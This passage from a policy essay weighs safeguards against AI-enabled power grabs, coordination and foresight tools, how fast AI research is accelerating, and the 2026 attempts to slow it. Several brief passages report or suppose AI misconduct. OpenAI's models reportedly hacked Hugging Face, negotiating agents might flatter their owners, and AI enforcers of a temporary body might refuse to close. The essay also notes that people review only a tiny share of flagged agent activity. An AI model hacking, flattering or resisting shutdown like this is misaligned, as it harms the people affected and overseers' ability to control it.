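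*C3AI* (2025) later pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. People could win the vote on a rule and still get a model that often doesn't follow it. Anthropic's staff also helped turn the public's statements into principles and then trained the model, so the company still had influence over the outcome at both stages, and nothing obliged it to use the result in its products.

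A panel of citizens chosen by lot could supervise those steps. It could approve the questions, compare the public's statements with the final principles, and order tests before the model was used. A supplier would find it hard to pack such a panel. Even if one person in 20 were loyal to the supplier, the chance that loyalists would form a majority of 50 randomly chosen people is practically zero.

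The company could still influence the panel through the experts who brief it, or through AI systems that write the briefings. Members would need time to learn the subject, which could delay each new model by months. In Camden's trial, citizens chosen by lot discussed social care, but supervising a software supplier is more technical. Panel members can judge whether a summary is fair, but they need independent engineers to tell them whether the model they tested is the one in use.

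### Global bodies with expiry dates

An expiry date protects people from an institution that outlives its purpose or falls into the wrong hands, because the institution ends unless its supporters win a renewal. Its opponents don't have to win a repeal, as they would with a permanent body.

MacAskill recommends expiry dates especially for decisions that people don't yet know enough to make well, such as those about the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. He also suggests that a term could end after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. This might matter if AI systems did a century's worth of research in ten years, because a 20-year term could then still be in force after the conditions it was designed for had changed.

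But an expiry date can bring back the commitment problem. Suppose States A and B create a joint authority for ten years, under which A holds 60 of the disputed 100. If A's chance of winning a war rises to 0.9 during that time, it can demand at least 80 when the authority comes up for renewal. B can foresee this, so it may refuse to join, or it may attack early. Expiry works better when members don't expect a large shift in power, or when the authority's most dangerous powers expire but the basic division of territory stays in force.

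Intelsat, which MacAskill cites as a temporary arrangement that worked, ran communications satellites and had no AI enforcers. A temporary body that had them might refuse to close. To prevent this, its members could keep control of something it needs, such as the computing centres that run its enforcers, and agree that its access ends unless they renew it.

### Defensive technology

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin uses "d/acc" to mean speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Examples include vaccines, early detection of new diseases and software that is hard to hack. MacAskill would add communication tools that autocracies can't easily censor. Such defences make it harder for one actor to dominate the rest, and they give communities some freedom to ignore competition.

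Defences cost money that people could spend on other things, and they can weaken unity, because a country that feels safe has less reason to join a coalition or accept inspections. Strong defences also protect bad governments, since neighbours can do less about a tyranny they can't threaten. People have long defended themselves with vaccines and encryption, but nobody knows whether defences can keep up with attackers who have very capable AI.

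### Which safeguards could survive a determined owner or government?

| Safeguard | Could the system's owner remove it? | Could a government remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and audits | Yes, unless a law or contract requires them | Yes, if it controls the auditors or can change the law |
| Wider access | Yes, by withdrawing the service | Yes, as the US government did in June 2026 |
| Several suppliers | Only by buying or outcompeting the others | Yes, if they all operate under its laws |
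| Checkable mediators | Yes for new versions, but others can keep using an older public one | Only partly, because people may keep copies |
| Citizen panels | Yes, if the company appoints them | Yes, though people would notice |
| Expiry dates | Yes, if the system can run without renewal | Yes, if it can hold on to the body's powers by force |
| Defensive technology | Hardly, once others can make it | Only partly, and it would harm its own people |

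Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect some to hold because no single actor can remove them. For example, a company can use its software to enforce terms of service that restrain the government, while the government oversees the company. Both safeguards could fail if the company and the government worked together.

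Anthropic's refusal of some military uses shows that a company can hold to its terms under pressure. But a government needs to find only one other supplier that agrees. Having many suppliers makes a corrupt company less dangerous, but it also makes one company's refusal less effective. The company that refuses loses the contract, just as the haulage company lost money on its human review. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would help, if the legislature had enough technical expertise to notice when the executive broke it.

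Physical dependence may be harder to remove. MacAskill notes that essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that new factories take a long time to build. These countries could refuse to supply a government that was using AI to seize power. That government would still have its existing chips, and the refusal would matter less if it could make its AI more capable without new ones.

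This suggests placing the most important safeguards with people who are outside the ruler's control and would lose by giving them up. Countries that make chips fit this description fairly well, but a company's own ethics board does not, because the company's owner can dismiss it. But outsiders can also block good decisions, or use what they control to get ahead in the race themselves.

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. An executive who expects independent audits, rival companies with similar models and a possible loss of chips may never try.

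## Would the tools come in time?

Audits, citizen panels and coalitions take years to set up, and they would be of little use once one company or government had become too powerful to resist. People also need to trust and use tools for foresight and coordination before advanced AI determines who holds power, but the same progress in AI that makes these tools possible also makes that outcome possible.

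In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that if AI automates research, the world could go quickly from nobody being able to steer to somebody steering very effectively. Some actors might complete the transition while others were still bewildered by the changes. But they think the broad coalition they hope for may still become feasible "before the critical moment". They also expect AI to transform much of the world before anyone is at risk of losing the future to it. That would leave a period in which AI is good enough to help people coordinate but not yet strong enough to make coordination pointless. They don't estimate how long that period would last.

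A simple calculation separates the parts of the problem. Suppose a tool becomes technically possible in year T, people need another a years to trust and adopt it, and AI settles who holds power in year D:

margin = D − T − a

If T is 1, a is 5 and D is 4, the margin is −2, so the tool comes into use two years too late. People could improve the margin by building the tool sooner, adopting it faster or delaying D. Nobody knows the real dates, and T and a vary a lot between tools.

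### Which tools are nearly ready?

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* assesses how close several tools are:

| Tool | What AI can already do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a group find common ground | Most of it, as the Habermas Machine showed | Protection against users who lie to the system or manipulate it |
| Negotiating for people | Bargain over small matters | Security for high stakes, and agents that serve their owner's real interests instead of flattering them |
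| Settling disputes | Read a contract, question both sides and explain a decision | Proven neutrality, and a way to judge conflicting evidence about events in the physical world |
| Checking compliance without revealing secrets | Perhaps some legal, financial and supply-chain audits | Very high reliability, especially against a party that tries to deceive the system |

Most of the tools that States A and B needed are unfinished, and Forethought also expects them to spread slowly. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt faster negotiation, but governments and diplomats respond less to these. Wealthy users may get the best service because some of the tools need a lot of computing power. People will also want to see an AI arbitrator decide many small cases fairly before they let it decide a large one, and courts will have to recognise its rulings. Forethought therefore suggests starting now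 with low-stakes trials, such as negotiating the temperature of an office.

Foresight tools are part of the same programme. In February 2026, Cotton-Barratt and others published designs including a search tool that would answer questions with probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters, and software that would work out the likely results of different plans.

### Building the tools sooner

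Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues against leaving all this to the market. When AI improves quickly, a small change in timing can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. If an inspection tool would come two months after the weapon it is meant to detect, speeding it up by three months puts it first. Forethought proposes four ways to do this:

1. Collect specialised training data and write good tests, such as a benchmark for negotiation.
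2. Build software around existing models so that they do one task better, even if the next generation of models soon makes that software obsolete.
3. Persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on these tools. This matters more as AI does more of the research.
4. Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, for example by designing better interfaces or preparing institutions to adopt the tools.

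The first three bring T forward, while the last shortens a.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that work on these tools might make little difference, because companies might build them anyway or cheaper AI might soon make today's work trivial to repeat. It recommends choosing tools that the market neglects and investing in things that last, such as good data. It also considers whether the work could speed up AI in general. Negotiation tools might attract more investment to AI but also draw talented people away from its core research, so the net effect is probably small. Tools that automate research in one field could help automate it in others, so the benefit of having them early has to outweigh the harm of having less time to prepare.

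Companies could also use coordination tools to fix prices, and plotters could use them to organise a coup. Tools that make promises credible also make threats credible. Forethought replies that someone will almost certainly build such tools, so careful people should get involved early. But the more certain the tools are to arrive anyway, the less there is to gain from hurrying them. The case for both early involvement and hurrying is strongest in diplomacy and public oversight, where buyers are slow and poor versions could do serious harm.

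### How fast is AI research speeding up?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (work that AI does entirely alone). "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI collaborates with people, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the figures on its own internal records, so outsiders can't easily check them.

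The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI speeds up much of the rest too, but speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes.

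Estimates of the overall gain differ. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' output needn't double the pace of progress.

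The larger question is whether each improvement in AI will lead to a bigger one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* using elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Suppose 1% better AI raises research output by 0.8%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.9%. A 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of 0.72%, which leads to one of about 0.52%, so the effect fades. If the product of the two elasticities were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last. Their rough calculation suggests that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger.

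Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI might improve quickly at AI research benchmarks but less at other valuable tasks. That would reduce the margin, because D could arrive early, while AI was still poor at understanding what two governments want.

Power could also shift without a self-sustaining acceleration. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is already on this path.

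All these figures come from inside a few companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the evidence "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements, including whether people can still oversee the work. As an example of the difficulty, Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

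### How fast do institutions change?

Tessler and colleagues hope that AI could greatly speed up consultations like the 20-year revision of the US kidney allocation rules. But their mediator speeds up drafting, which can't have taken much of that time. Critics objected that the old rules might treat older people unfairly or ignore how urgently some patients needed a transplant. Doctors and patients then had to accept a new formula for helping decide who received a kidney. AI could help collect and compare the objections, but people might still need years to trust the result.

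In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue that societies needed decades of deliberate investment to adapt to industrialisation, electrification and the internet. They complain that spending on preparing institutions for AI is a tiny fraction of spending on making AI more capable.

Some changes have been faster. In 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with China. Volunteer programmers helped to defuse the crisis, and Taiwan went on to use Polis and similar tools in public consultations. When Covid arrived about six years later, the same civic infrastructure produced live maps showing where people could get masks. Taiwan had these tools before the pandemic, but it took an earlier crisis to get them built. India also moved quickly. Its digital identity and payment systems gave hundreds of millions of people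 access to banking, but some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions when identity checks failed.

A government can act within hours when it only has to stop something, as the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Getting rival governments to trust the same inspector takes much longer, and no single government can order it.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

According to The Next Web, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, with a way for others to verify compliance. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the response. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen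 Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted AI companies to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

Some companies acted on their own. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI.

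Two agreements followed at the end of September. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and talks on very advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary White House accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Both may build trust, but they deal with safety and communication rather than speed.

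A slowdown between rivals is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill gives two reasons for hope. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to risk an upheaval, and rivals with good spies would soon notice cheating. Suppose each country gains 3 points a month if both go slowly and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gains 5. Each country gains 36 points over a year if both keep the agreement. If one cheats and its rival notices after a month and starts racing too, the cheater gains only 5 + 11 × 1 = 16, and it would have to stay undetected for more than six months to do better than 36.

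That calculation fails if a few months' lead is enough to dominate the other side for good. MacAskill recognises that progress could be so fast at its peak that a country might hope to leap ahead before its rival found out. Better inspection would expose cheating sooner, but reliable inspection is among the tools that aren't ready.

### What slowing would gain and lose

If the coordination tools need better AI, slowing AI also delays the tools. In the earlier example, T was 1, a was 5 and D was 4. A three-year pause starting today delays both T and D by three years, so the margin stays at −2. A three-year pause starting in year 2, when the tool already exists, delays only D, and the margin rises to +1. The best time to slow down is therefore after the tools become possible and before AI settles who holds power. That period may be short, and people may recognise it only afterwards.

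An early pause would still help if people used it to prepare. Courts could decide how to treat an AI arbitrator's rulings, engineers could design hardware that neither side can tamper with, and governments could practise with the tools that already work. If this preparation cut the adoption time after the pause from five years to two and a half, the margin would rise from −2 to +0.5 years.

Slowing AI progress would do harm if a tool needed more advanced AI than the systems that settle who holds power. If those systems were four years away and the tool were five, halving the speed of progress would make that eight and ten years. Someone would then hold power for two years before the tool became possible, instead of one. It would be better to speed up the tool itself, if anyone could.

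Slowing also delays everything else people want from AI, including medical research. If only cautious countries slow down, the others will take the lead. MacAskill makes the same point about rules that add to the cost of AI development, and thinks such rules would probably need international agreement.

He suggests limits that countries could check more easily, such as a maximum number of new chips or power stations each year. Factories and power stations are hard to hide, so inspectors could start work before the AI tools were ready. These limits would slow the growth of computing power and industry, but would do much less to slow software improvements, which a company can make with the chips it already has.
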